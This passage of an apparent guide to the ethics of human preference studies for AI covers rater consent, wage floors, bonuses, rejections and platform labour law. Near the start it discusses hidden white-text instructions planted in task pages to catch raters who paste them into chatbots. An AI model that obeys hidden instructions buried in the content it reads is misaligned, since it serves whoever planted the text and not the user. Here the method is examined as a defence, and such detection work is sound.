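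A general warning like that is enough for consent, because hidden checks would not deter anyone who meant to do the work. But the checks can wrongly implicate honest raters who find the hidden text by accident. Screen readers for blind people may read white text aloud, and the text becomes visible when someone highlights the paragraph or pastes it into a translator. The line asking for the phrase was not addressed to language models, so an honest rater could have taken it for an ordinary instruction, followed it and looked like a cheat. A lab that copies the method should begin every hidden line with "If you are an AI model" and ask a flagged rater for an explanation before acting.

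### Studies that change how raters judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise a different problem, because they set out to alter the judgements themselves. Training a reward model requires an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption is often wrong. Most researchers adjust the assumption, but this team tried to influence people to choose in line with it.

Raters compared short clips of a vehicle crossing a grid. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination, and lost points for using fuel and hitting a sheep. One common assumption is that people prefer the clip with more points. Another is that they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each move falls short of the best one available. These assumptions can predict different preferences, because a vehicle may pick up a coin while driving away from its destination.

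The researchers tried three ways of moving raters towards one assumption or the other:

- **Displaying a number.** Raters saw each clip's points, or its shortfall from the best play, with no instruction to use it. Choices moved significantly towards whichever measure was on the screen.
- **Teaching a method.** Raters learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. Both measures took hold, but in a new game only the simpler one, counting points, carried over. Raters who had learned the harder measure reported more trouble staying focused.
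- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the original game.

The teaching and question experiments had only nine or ten raters in each group, so a few unusual people could have influenced the results. Still, it is striking that a number on the screen affected people's choices when nobody had told them to use it.

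The team stresses that it tried to change only how raters turned their preferences into choices, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in the game, because the researchers set the points, but it is less clear with plans. If a lab teaches raters to judge software plans only by the chance of finishing on time, a rater who dislikes a plan because it means working every weekend will still dislike it, but their answers will no longer show this.

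The information a lab should give raters depends on its method. If it teaches them a rule, it can tell them, "We will teach you a way to compare plans and ask you to use it, even where you would choose differently." This doesn't interfere with the study, because the lab wants raters to follow the rule. If the lab is comparing two wordings of a question, telling raters about both would spoil the comparison. It can withhold that detail if raters agree in advance that some information will be held back, and explain it afterwards, since few people would refuse to take part over the wording of a question. In either case, the lab should not tell raters that it just wants their own opinion. It should also warn them that learning a method and applying it for two hours is tiring.

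### Raters who find it hard to refuse

The consent rule requires researchers to minimise "coercion or undue influence". Coercion usually means a threat. Undue influence is harder to define, but it covers offers and relationships that make refusing unreasonably difficult. A crowd worker with rent due may accept a task that a richer person would turn down, and some people conclude that the worker's consent is not really free.

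The contrary argument is that overriding that choice is paternalistic. Needing money gives someone a stronger reason to take paid work but does not make them worse at deciding. Turning poor workers away, or lowering the pay so that it tempts nobody, leaves them with an alternative they evidently thought was worse. Either step would also remove poor people's views from the study.

This argument is largely right about ordinary plans. It does not excuse a lab that leaves out facts, because a worker who was never told about the training has made no choice about it to respect. It also does not justify terms that make workers lose money by leaving. The better response to financial pressure is to keep the worker and improve the terms. The argument is weakest for very disturbing material, where people may misjudge how they will react and a platform offers little support afterwards.

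Students face pressure to take part when their own teacher is running the study. Lim and colleagues recruited through announcements in courses that the principal investigator taught, and paid with gift cards. Gift cards keep participation separate from grades, but a student may still wonder whether the teacher will notice who volunteers. A colleague could handle sign-ups and keep the names from the teacher until the course ends. Course credit adds to the pressure, since students who refuse can lose marks. A lecturer who offers it should also offer another assignment that takes about as long and earns the same credit, because students are not very free to refuse if the only alternative is a ten-page essay.

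### Leaving without losing the pay

Workers who return a submission on Prolific give up the pay, so someone who needs the money has little freedom to withdraw 80 minutes into a two-hour task. Lim and colleagues paid students who left early for the part they had completed. Of the 64 who began, 13 did not finish, and the researchers excluded their partial responses from the analysis.

The obvious objection to paying people who leave early is the cost. If a fifth of the people who start the invented lab's study leave halfway through and receive half pay, the bill rises by about an eighth. For every 100 people who start, the lab pays 80 in full and 20 at half rate, so it spends the equivalent of 90 full payments to get 80 complete sets. But each comparison of two plans is independent of the others, so the lab can use the finished ones if the rater agrees, and it then loses very little. It could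 also post the six comparisons as separately paid tasks, which would make it simple for raters to leave.

Withdrawing answers is different from stopping work, and the consent form should give a deadline for it. The lab cannot recall copies of a dataset once it is published, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is rarely practical. The lab also meant to keep no key linking answers to platform IDs, so it would not know which answers to delete. It can solve this by giving each rater a random code at the start to quote when asking for deletion.

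### A consent text for the lab

The text below is for the lab's study of 100 pairs of software plans. The details are invented, and square brackets mark what the lab has to fill in.

> **Compare plans for software projects.** This is a research study by [university]. You will read six pairs of plans written by AI systems and choose the better plan in each pair. It takes about two hours and pays [amount]. Taking part is voluntary, and you can stop at any time.

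This paragraph also goes in the listing, so that people see it before they claim a place.

> We will use your choices to compare systems made by [company] and [company], and to see whether programmers choose differently from other people. We will not train an AI system on your choices. We will publish them without your name or platform ID, and after that anyone, including a company, may use them to train AI systems.

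The last sentence will cost the lab some raters. Without it, the sentence about training would give a false impression.

> We will not tell you which system wrote which plan until you finish. Some questions check that you are reading. The pages also contain hidden text to detect answers written by chatbots. If you come across it, ignore it.

This covers hidden authorship, attention checks and white text, but to cover swapped labels the lab would have to add: "Some of what we tell you about the plans may be untrue. We will correct it at the end, and you can then withdraw your answers. Please continue only if you agree to this."

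> We have read all the plans. Two describe software for secretly tracking another person's phone. You may skip any pair without losing pay.

If the lab had not read the plans, it would have to say so and could not honestly be this specific.

> If you stop early, we will pay you for the pairs you have judged and ask whether we may keep those answers. Your code is [code]. If you send it to us before [date], we will delete your answers. After that date, your answers will be public and we cannot withdraw them.

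The rater should be able to save the code before starting, since someone who closes the page halfway through may never see a final screen.

> Questions: [researcher]. Complaints: [ethics board], which is not part of the research team.
>
> Before you start: could a company use your choices to train an AI system? [Yes / No]

The correct answer is yes, but many people who skim the form will probably answer no, because they will remember the lab's promise and miss the sentence after it.

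## Setting a fair hourly rate

The lab's consent text doesn't state the pay yet. To fill in the amount, the lab has to convert a payment per task into an hourly wage, because platforms pay by the task and nearly every standard of fair pay is hourly.

Suppose the lab offers $5 per judgement and the median judgement takes 20 minutes. A rater who works at that pace earns $15 an hour, one who needs 30 minutes earns $10, and one who finishes in 12 earns $25. About half of all judgements take longer than the median, so raters will earn less than $15 an hour on them even if the lab's time estimate is exactly right.

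The $15 hourly rate also covers only the time spent judging. Six judgements take two hours and pay $30, but if the consent form and instructions take another ten minutes, the rater earns $13.85 an hour. This is the effective hourly wage, which is total pay divided by all the time a worker spent, including time on any screening test and any work the researcher rejected.

A bad time estimate does more damage. Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock, in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, describe an invented but typical worker who accepts a "ten minute survey" for a dollar. It takes nearly half an hour, so a wage that looked like $6 an hour is really about $2. (The researcher then rejects the work.)

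Earlham College's *Earlham IRB Online Subject Pool Ethical Guidelines* (2021) tell researchers to have several students from outside the project complete the task, reading every page, before they estimate how long it takes. A pilot with a few crowd workers would be even better, since students may read faster or slower than the people who will do the job.

The pilot should cover every version of the task. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had some raters read pairs of AI responses and others listen to them. A comparison took 79 seconds on average in text and 136 seconds in audio. The researchers report paying $12 an hour. If they had timed only the text version and offered everyone the same sum, the listeners would have earned about $7 an hour. Raters also sped up as they went, so a pilot with one pair per person would overestimate the time needed for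 six pairs.

### Paying for slower raters

The lab could pay everyone as if each judgement took 30 minutes. That is $7.50 per judgement and $2,250 for all 300, compared with $1,500 at the original rate. Alternatively, it could pay $5 per judgement and top up the slowest quarter of judgements. If those 75 judgements take 30 minutes each, the top-up is $2.50 per judgement and the total is $1,687.50.

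The top-up is $562.50 cheaper, but it misses people who are only somewhat slow. A rater who takes 24 minutes is outside the slowest quarter, so they get no top-up and earn $12.50 an hour. It would be fairer to pay 25 cents for every minute beyond 20. If another quarter of the judgements take 24 minutes, this adds $75 and brings the total to $1,762.50.

Flat payment is simple, and nobody has to decide whether a rater spent extra minutes studying a plan or doing something else. If the lab announces in advance that it will top up pay for extra time, raters have a reason to take longer than they need. But a secret top-up won't help slow readers who give up halfway because the pay looks poor. The lab can announce the top-up and cap the number of minutes it will pay for.

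Any fixed payment per judgement also rewards rushing. At $5 a judgement, a rater who skims each pair in five minutes earns $60 an hour. This matters for plans because raters in He and colleagues' study distrusted few of the flawed ones. A top-up doesn't remove the incentive to rush, but it keeps careful raters from being underpaid for taking longer.

Prolific mostly leaves this problem to researchers. The base reward is the same for every participant, however long they take. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the company checks a study's hourly rate using the median completion time. If that rate falls below the platform's minimum, Prolific asks the researcher to make an adjustment payment. Nearly half the raters could therefore earn less than the minimum without Prolific requesting an adjustment. Prolific could evidently do better, because it already has "dynamic rewards" that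 pay for recorded working time, but only for a small group of research partners.

### Choosing a floor

The lab also needs a reason for choosing $15 rather than $8 or $20. Researchers usually cite a legal minimum wage or the platform's own rules, and these differ widely. Prolific requires at least $8 (or £6) an hour and recommends $12 (£9). The minimum wage for 2026 is $15.15 in Arizona, according to SHRM's *New Minimum Wages* (2025), and $16.90 in California, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

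| Floor | Per hour | Per 20-minute judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US federal minimum wage | $7.25 | $2.42 |
| Prolific's minimum | $8.00 | $2.67 |
| Prolific's recommended rate | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| Arizona's minimum wage, 2026 | $15.15 | $5.05 |
| California's minimum wage, 2026 | $16.90 | $5.63 |

The lab's task takes about 100 hours, so moving from the lowest floor to the highest adds $965 to the bill.

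The platform's minimum is the hardest floor to defend, although it is the easiest to use. Prolific, a British company, sets its minimum at £6 an hour, less than half the UK's main minimum wage of £12.71 from April 2026. That is also well below the £10.85 that Lancaster University's *National Living Wage rises by 4.1% for 2.4 million people* gives for workers aged 18 to 20. Prolific competes with other platforms for researchers' money, so its minimum reflects what it can require researchers to pay without driving them away.

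Paying raters the minimum wage where the researcher works treats them like assistants the lab might have hired locally. It also stops the lab from saving money just by sending the work somewhere poorer. *Addressing Repetition in Crowdsourcing* (van Berkel, Schneiders and Jacobsen, 2022) notes that researchers who write about crowd work often recommend this rate. Workers themselves have asked for less. *Payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, a template letter to researchers who underpay, quotes guidelines written by workers that define underpayment as anything below the US federal minimum wage, which Congress last raised in 2009.

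The argument for basing pay on the minimum wage where the rater lives is that rent and food cost more in some places than in others. This works well when the rater lives somewhere more expensive than the researcher. But when the rater lives somewhere cheaper, a lab in California can pay them a tenth of what it pays another rater for the same judgement and keep the difference.

A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs to cover basic costs. Despite its name, the UK's "National Living Wage" is just the legal minimum for adults. The independent Living Wage Foundation set its own rate at £13.45 an hour in October 2025. A living wage is relevant even to a two-hour study, because people who do crowd work for a living fill their weeks with short tasks. If every researcher treats the payment as pocket money, a full week of these tasks won't cover a worker's basic costs.

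NeurIPS, where many preference studies appear, has two conflicting rules on minimum pay. The code of ethics in its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires researchers to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out", which is presumably where the rater is. The conference's checklist, which Broukhim and colleagues reprint, attributes to the same code a minimum set by "the country of the data collector". For an American lab with raters in London, the handbook requires £12.71 an hour, while $7.25 could satisfy the checklist. Penalties can include losing the publication, so authors would be wise to pay the higher rate.

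Broukhim and colleagues work in San Diego and recruited raters across the United States. In their checklist answer, they justify paying $12 an hour as "above the US federal minimum wage". It is, and Prolific recommends the same rate, but it is $4.90 below California's minimum. Based on the average time per comparison, their 106 main raters worked about 66 hours in total, so matching California's minimum would have cost roughly $330 more.

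### The pay in two planning studies

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) compared language models with people at a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. In a first study, they paid 50 people on Prolific $8.12 an hour to write a plan. In a second, they paid 97 people $10.29 an hour to do the same, and 48 of these also judged whether a plan from GPT-4 was correct. An ethics board approved the research.

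Every participant started with a 50-cent bonus and lost it if their plan failed. A successful plan added 50 cents in the first study and a dollar in the second. In the first study, 11 of the 50 participants failed to produce a valid plan, so under these rules they would have received no bonus.

Several of the researchers were at Arizona State University. The Industrial Commission of Arizona's *New 2023 Minimum Wage* (2022) announced that the state minimum would rise from $12.80 to $13.85 on January 1, 2023. The first study appears in Valmeekam and colleagues' preprint of February 2023, so one of those two rates almost certainly applied when it ran, and $8.12 is more than $4 below both. The second study used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so its pay should be compared with $13.85. If the $10.29 excludes bonuses, a participant who earned the full $1.50 bonus in half an hour made $13.29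 an hour, still slightly below the state minimum.

The studies did meet weaker standards, since both rates were above the federal minimum wage. Haycraft Mee (2022), in *Increased minimum participant reward*, announced that Prolific had raised its minimum from $6.50 to $8 that April, so $8.12 is 12 cents above it. The researchers probably broke no wage law, because their participants were not employees and may have lived anywhere. But they paid less than the minimum wage for employees working near their campus.

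The consent form listed an expected time of 25 to 35 minutes and pay of $5 to $8. At $8.12 an hour, $5 corresponds to 37 minutes of work. If $5 was the base payment, people in the first study typically took longer than the form stated, which could have unintentionally turned a reasonable offer into a poor wage.

Cost is a weak excuse for the lower rate. At half an hour each, raising all 147 participants to $13.85 an hour would have added about $315, less than the $380 the researchers spent running their experiments on GPT-4.

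### What crowd workers earn

In the best-known measurement of crowd workers' pay, Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk in 2018. Van Berkel and colleagues report that the average worker earned $3.13 an hour and only 4.2 percent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The hourly figure is much lower than most advertised rates because Hara's team counted unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks.

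For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage gave 100 Mechanical Turk workers a browser plug-in that logged what they did all day. A third of their working time was unpaid, and their median wage including that time was $2.83 an hour.

Those figures are for a platform that has now closed, and they don't show that raters on Prolific earn $3 an hour. But Prolific's minimum hourly rate covers only the time between starting a study and finishing it. Someone who takes only studies paying $12 an hour and spends a third of the working day looking for them earns $8 an hour.

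Newer pay figures for people who rate AI output are higher but show the same problem of unpaid time. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, many of whom rate model responses for contractors. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. About a quarter said they also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and most were not paid for waiting. With eight unpaid hours, the same weekly pay would be spread over 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. A union's survey may attract workers with complaints, and people remember their hours imperfectly, so these results are less reliable than the logged data.

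New workers earn less than average because many researchers admit only people who have already completed many tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that a Mechanical Turk worker needed about two and a quarter months of full-time, badly paid work to qualify for better-paid tasks. Researchers who pay well but require a long record therefore rely on workers having already done badly paid work for others. A study by He and colleagues required 40 successful submissions, a much lower barrier.

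### Whether low pay can wrong someone who agreed to it

Rater and researcher both gain from a $4-an-hour study, or they would not take part. Many people conclude that there is nothing to complain about. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be voluntary, leave both sides better off and still be exploitative. Applied to raters, the argument runs as follows:

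1. It is wrong to use someone's weak bargaining position to keep an unfairly large share of the gains from a deal, even if the other person consents and benefits.
2. Crowd workers are in a weak position. Researchers set the price, workers cannot negotiate, and some need the money this week.
3. A lab that could easily pay $15 an hour and pays $4 keeps an unfairly large share because of that weakness.
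4. So the lab wrongs its raters, although they agreed and are better off.

Defenders of low pay usually attack the first premise. They argue that the lab has no duty to run the study, and that nobody would call it wrong not to run it, even though the raters would then get nothing. Offering them something, they conclude, can't be worse. Matt Zwolinski makes this argument in defense of sweatshops in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), and it is hard to answer if only harm can make a deal wrong.

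Having no duty to hire people doesn't entitle a lab to hire them on any terms it likes, even if the work leaves them better off. A lab that paid women half as much as men would leave every woman better off than if it had cancelled the study, but almost everyone would still call this wrong. The question is then which terms are unfair.

The third premise needs a standard of fair pay. Wertheimer suggests roughly the price that would emerge in a competitive market where neither side can take advantage of the other's special difficulties. A platform with thousands of workers and researchers looks like such a market, so perhaps $4 is fair.

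In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri found that a researcher who cut pay on Mechanical Turk by 10 percent lost only about 1 percent of the available work. In a competitive market, workers would have gone elsewhere. This suggests that researchers had great power to set wages, and that paying the going rate didn't show they had refrained from using it. The same doubt applies to the "competitive pricing rate" that Prolific displays when a researcher sets up a study, which compares the study's reward with what its audience typically sees.

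In *Needs Exploitation* (2008), Jeremy Snyder argues that because workers depend on their employers, employers must give up some of their gains until their workers reach a decent minimum. This seems right for a vendor that takes up most of a contractor's week. It is less clear what the duty requires of a lab that hires a rater once, for two hours. The lab provides only a small part of that rater's income, but it can at least pay a rate that would be enough to live on if other researchers paid it too.

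### Whether higher pay means less work

The practical objection to paying more is that a fixed budget then employs fewer people. A lab with $1,500 can buy 300 judgements at $5 each or 200 at $7.50. If each rater makes six judgements, the higher rate employs 33 raters instead of 50, and 17 people lose $30 they would have been glad to earn.

Those 17 people do lose out, and people who write codes of ethics should take the argument more seriously than they usually do. But the raters as a group still receive $1,500 at the higher rate, for 67 hours of work instead of 100. Much of the loss falls on the lab, because its results become less precise. If raters prefer one model's plans 60 percent of the time and every judgement is independent, the standard error (a measure of how far the result would vary by chance) rises from about 2.8 to 3.5 percentage points. A study that can afford $1,500 can often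 find another $750, and then no rater loses a place.

The argument is stronger if the lab can stop hiring people altogether. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings from AI models could replace or help sort some human judgements. A developer who mainly wants cheap labels may well switch to AI ratings, and the total paid to raters would then fall. A lab that wants to know what people prefer is less able to switch, because it would still need human judgements to check the AI ratings.

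Johnston and colleagues ask researchers to pay crowd workers more rather than boycott crowd work, because a boycott would hurt the people who rely on it. They built a website where researchers could publicly promise a minimum wage for a project. Most of the academics they surveyed in 2018 and 2021 said they would be willing to make such a promise, but wages had not meaningfully increased, according to the same article. Evidently, willingness in a survey does little to raise pay until a journal or an ethics board asks researchers for the hourly rate.

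### Whether pay can be too high

Ethics boards have traditionally worried about researchers paying too much. Some boards treat generous payment as undue influence because it might tempt people to ignore risks, so they may question a rate of $25 an hour but not $5.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel set out what this worry requires in *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004). An inducement is undue only if it meets four conditions:

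1. The researcher offers something valuable.
2. The offer is so large that it is hard to resist.
3. It leads the person to exercise poor judgement.
4. That poor judgement exposes the person to a serious risk of harm.

Emanuel argues that pay is an undue inducement only if it offers people something they want, is so large that it is hard to refuse, leads them to judge poorly, and so exposes them to a risk of serious harm. Many good jobs meet the first two conditions. Comparing plans for software projects doesn't meet the fourth at any rate of pay, because the work carries almost no risk for a tempted rater to overlook. Emanuel concludes that if a review board has approved only studies with reasonable risks, high pay cannot lure people into unreasonable ones.

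A review board considers the risk to a typical rater, which may not be enough when the material is disturbing. Someone who has survived a suicide attempt may face a much greater risk from reading plans for self-harm, but might click past the warning for $50 an hour. Cutting the pay to $5 would be a poor remedy, because the most desperate people would then be the most likely to accept, and they would earn less for the same distress.

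Halpern and colleagues (2021) added randomised payments of up to $500 to two real clinical trials. Higher payments increased enrolment in one, but the researchers found no evidence in either that money made people disregard risk. This gives some reassurance about paying people to read plans, which is a considerably less serious undertaking than joining a clinical trial.

High pay may lead people to lie about their skills to get the work. That risk is a reason to test their skills, but it has little to do with whether they consent freely.

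### What the law requires

In most places, the law requires very little of the lab. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, a guideline from a group that helps crowd workers rate researchers, says that crowd workers are legally contractors, so minimum wage laws don't protect them. The platforms write this status into their terms, as Johnston and colleagues explain.

Whether a worker is legally an employee depends not only on what the contract calls them. Under US federal law, courts consider whether the worker depends economically on the business or runs their own. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A university lab could plausibly argue this about rating plans, but a company whose whole business is selling human ratings would find it much harder.

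Crowd workers have sued several companies over pay and employment status. In an early case, *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, workers who did small online tasks claimed they were owed the federal minimum wage. The company settled for about $585,000, so no court decided whether they were employees. In December 2024, a former worker sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid the people who trained AI models for its customers. Surge AI, a competitor, faced a similar suit in May 2025. These allegations do not establish that the companies broke the law.

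In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked shop displays through a crowd work platform was an employee. He was free to refuse all tasks, but the platform's level system gave him better access to work if he kept accepting them, and the court treated that pressure as a form of control. Using approval rates to decide who can join studies could raise a similar question about employment status, although Prolific's workers choose among tasks from many researchers.

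The EU's Platform Work Directive makes such claims easier. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive sets no minimum wage, but workers who win employee status become entitled to their country's minimum wage, if it has one. A vendor that tracks raters' time and caps their hours seems more likely to be treated as an employer than a website where people choose their own surveys.

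The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists pay, safety, social security and the correct classification of workers among the gaps the treaty addresses.

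Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that the treaty applies to platform workers whatever their employment status, so self-employed raters don't have to win a classification case first. The treaty also addresses data work, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those countries then have to pass or adapt their own laws. A rater who earns $4 an hour today therefore cannot sue under the treaty to recover the underpayment.

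### Filling in the amount

The invented lab therefore has to choose its own rate. Its raters live across the United States, and Prolific verifies their country but not their state. A rate of $17 an hour clears the minimum in both Arizona and California, although a few states and cities set higher ones. The session lasts two hours and ten minutes with instructions, which comes to just under $37. The listing can say:

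> This study takes about two hours and ten minutes, including instructions, and pays $37. If you need longer, we will pay $17 an hour for the extra time, up to four hours in total.

For 50 raters, the base cost is $1,850. If a quarter of them take 24 minutes per pair and another quarter take 30, the extra pay comes to about $300, so the lab should budget around $2,150 before the platform's fees.

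## Bonuses, rejected work and unequal pay

The lab now advertises $17 an hour, but a rater can still receive less. Part of that sum may turn out to be a bonus the rater fails to earn, and the lab pays nothing for work it rejects. Even a rater who receives the full amount may have reason to complain if the lab paid someone else twice as much for the same judgements.

### Bonuses that make up the wage

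*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers reported bonuses in 52 of them, most often for accuracy, and rarely explained how they chose the amount. One team paid $1 for finishing the task and $5 more for scoring above 65 percent, so a worker who scored 64 percent earned $1 and one who scored 66 percent earned $6.

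A bonus for reaching a cut-off score partly rewards luck when there are only a few questions. Suppose a lab asked each rater whether six plans would work and paid a bonus for at least five correct answers. A rater who is right 80 percent of the time would miss the bonus in about one session out of three.

The lab could also advertise "up to $17 an hour" when it means $12 an hour plus a $5 hourly bonus. For a session of two hours and ten minutes, a worker would be guaranteed $26, and almost $11 more would depend on the bonus. The base pay alone should meet the lab's chosen pay standard.

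In experiments on Mechanical Turk, large enough bonuses for good work improved its quality and cost less than guaranteed payments of the same size. Raising the base pay with no bonus also helped. Prolific warns that performance bonuses may make people nervous about their pay and lead to cheating, which in a preference study is easiest to do by asking a chatbot.

Some bonuses protect workers' hourly rate rather than reward performance. ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset in which specialists checked AI answers to questions from their own fields, paid them extra when the work took longer than expected.

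### Why a preference has no correct answer

The question "Which plan would you rather use?" has no correct answer. A researcher who wants to pay for "correct" preferences has to decide what counts as correct, usually by the majority's choice or an expert's. Raters then have a reason to guess what other people will choose.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer plan A to plan B, three raters judge the pair, and the lab pays each rater a $1 bonus for siding with the majority. A rater who picks A gets the dollar unless both of the others pick B, so the expected bonus is 96 cents. A rater who prefers B and says so can expect only 36 cents. The lab is in effect paying people less for having a minority preference, and those who notice have a reason to pick A instead. The published result may then show near-unanimous support for A even though a fifth of people prefer B.

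*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that paying workers for agreeing with each other encourages "uninformative equilibria", where everyone does well by giving the same answer whatever they think. If all the raters picked the longer plan without reading either, they would all earn the full bonus. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) cites a proof that, under one well-known scheme, always answering "good" or always answering "bad" can pay better than telling the truth.

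In a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, each rater gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, and raters also earn points for accurate predictions. If 40 percent choose plan B when people predicted 25 percent, B scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. Plan A, chosen by 60 percent when people predicted 75 percent, scores about −0.22, so a minority answer can earn more than the majority's.

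The method suits preferences because it assumes that two people with different answers can both be right. Flat pay is still better for preferences, because the method needs enough responses to estimate the share of raters giving each answer, and the lab has only three for each pair. It would also be hard to explain to raters why a logarithmic formula had reduced their pay.

### When an accuracy bonus is fair

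A bonus for accuracy is easier to defend when the lab asks workers about a fact. Chen and colleagues could pay for correct verdicts because their robot either delivered the balls or did not. Valmeekam and colleagues also paid bonuses in block-stacking studies, where a program could check the plans. Some faults in software plans are just as definite, such as a step that reads a file no earlier step has created.

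The lab should decide the correct answers before any rater starts, and tell raters which questions count towards the bonus. It also has to make sure that raters can't earn the bonus by approving every plan. If 70 percent of the plans are sound, a rater who approves them all without reading them passes a 65 percent accuracy cut-off.

Paying different bonuses for sound and flawed plans solves this. With seven sound plans and three flawed ones, the lab could pay 30 cents for each sound plan a rater accepts and 70 cents for each flawed plan they reject. A rater who accepts every plan or rejects every plan would earn $2.10, while one who judges all ten correctly would earn $4.20. If the same raters also say which plan they prefer, the bonus should not depend on that answer.

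### Prizes and deductions

Researchers sometimes save money by rewarding only the best raters. In one study that Kaur and colleagues quote, the two people who earned the most virtual money received large bonuses. Planorama offered $50 prizes. If the lab has $250 to spare, it could give $50 to each of the top five raters or $5 to all 50. The $50 prizes sound more exciting in a listing, but 45 people would get nothing extra for the same hours of work. Ranking raters also makes no sense when they are giving preferences, because no rater's preference is more correct than another's.

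Prolific's *Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?* rules out prizes, draws and lotteries but allows cash bonuses through the platform. The rule seems to target rewards the company cannot verify, so a cash bonus for the top five might be acceptable, though it would be a poor way to spend the $250.

Other researchers deduct money for mistakes. One team in the review added 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. This penalty is fairly mild, since a worker who guesses at random between two options still gains 1.5 cents per question on average. Kaur and colleagues suggest that penalties might increase motivation because people feel losses more strongly than gains, but they also ask whether penalties raise ethical concerns. Penalties do raise concerns if they come out of base pay, because an honest mistake could then push someone below the wage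 they agreed to.

In one case from the review, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thoroughness, but they held no contest and paid everyone. An ethics board should treat this as deception because the researchers wanted people to believe that they might miss out, even though nobody lost money and "at least" made the statement technically true. Workers who discover such tricks may also stop believing what the next researcher tells them about pay.

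### What a rejection costs

Rejection is rare. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), the study by Hara and colleagues that reported the $3.13 average wage, includes about a million tasks that were either approved or rejected, of which only 0.6 percent were rejected. Workers may have kept the figure low by returning tasks they feared would be rejected.

Crowd workers have good reason to fear rejection, since they can lose future work as well as the pay. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) argues that workers who make an honest effort should be paid.

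The case for allowing rejections is that some workers make no effort. *Boomerang* (2019), a proposal for a fairer reputation system, says that researchers who accept everything are easily exploited, and that workers then submit poor work without fear. This is a reasonable argument for rejecting gibberish, but a poor one for rejecting work that is merely disappointing. Prolific suggests paying for disappointing work but leaving it out of the analysis.

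### Turning a warning into a rule

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had raters on Prolific compare pairs of AI answers to see whether people share AI models' preference for long, jargon-filled or flattering text. Each submission paid $1 and was estimated to take three to four minutes, which works out to at least $15 an hour if the estimate was right. Raters could choose "Tie" and had to justify their choice. The instructions warned that "submissions lacking sufficient detail or care cannot be accepted".

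The researchers' aim was sensible, because a written reason is some evidence that a rater has read both answers. But a rater cannot tell from this warning how much to write. Justifications should be "detailed" according to the instructions, but "brief" according to the paper's description of the task. The researchers could therefore reject a careful rater who writes one good sentence and accept a careless one who pads out a paragraph, which would be awkward in a study of whether people prefer padding.

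The study also required an approval rate of at least 99 percent. If a rater with 50 approved submissions had this one-dollar task rejected, their rate would fall to about 98 percent. They would then need another 49 approvals to qualify for the same team's next study.

Prolific probably would not support a rejection based on that warning alone. It accepts low effort as a reason only if the lack of effort is objectively clear and the researcher clearly specified what the task required. Its other grounds are also fairly concrete. Researchers may reject a rater who:

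- fails an attention check in a study shorter than five minutes, or several in a longer one
- skips a crucial question, other than a demographic one
- finishes more than three standard deviations faster than the average
- submits text that a chatbot wrote or that the rater copied from elsewhere

The speed rule protects fast readers, but its cut-off may be too low for it ever to apply. If the lab's sessions average 130 minutes with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, the cut-off of three standard deviations below the mean is minus five minutes.

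Rejecting work only after several failed attention checks greatly reduces the number of attentive raters who lose their pay. Suppose the lab includes four checks and an attentive rater has a 5 percent chance of failing each one. If the lab rejected work after one failure, about nine of 50 attentive raters would lose their pay. If it required two failures, the expected number would be less than one.

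Chatbot detection is harder to turn into a firm rule. Prolific advises researchers to consider the rater's explanation and to ask its support team when unsure. The lab could pay in doubtful cases and exclude the answers. Wrongly paying five people would cost it $185, which seems better than withholding $37 from an honest rater and marking their record.

### Giving raters a way to appeal

Good advice to researchers needs to be backed by some control over what they do. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* told people who posted tasks on Mechanical Turk to reject work only for a clear lack of effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for misreading unclear instructions. But in Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, workers described rejections for the researcher's own errors, or with no more explanation than "Wrong Answer".

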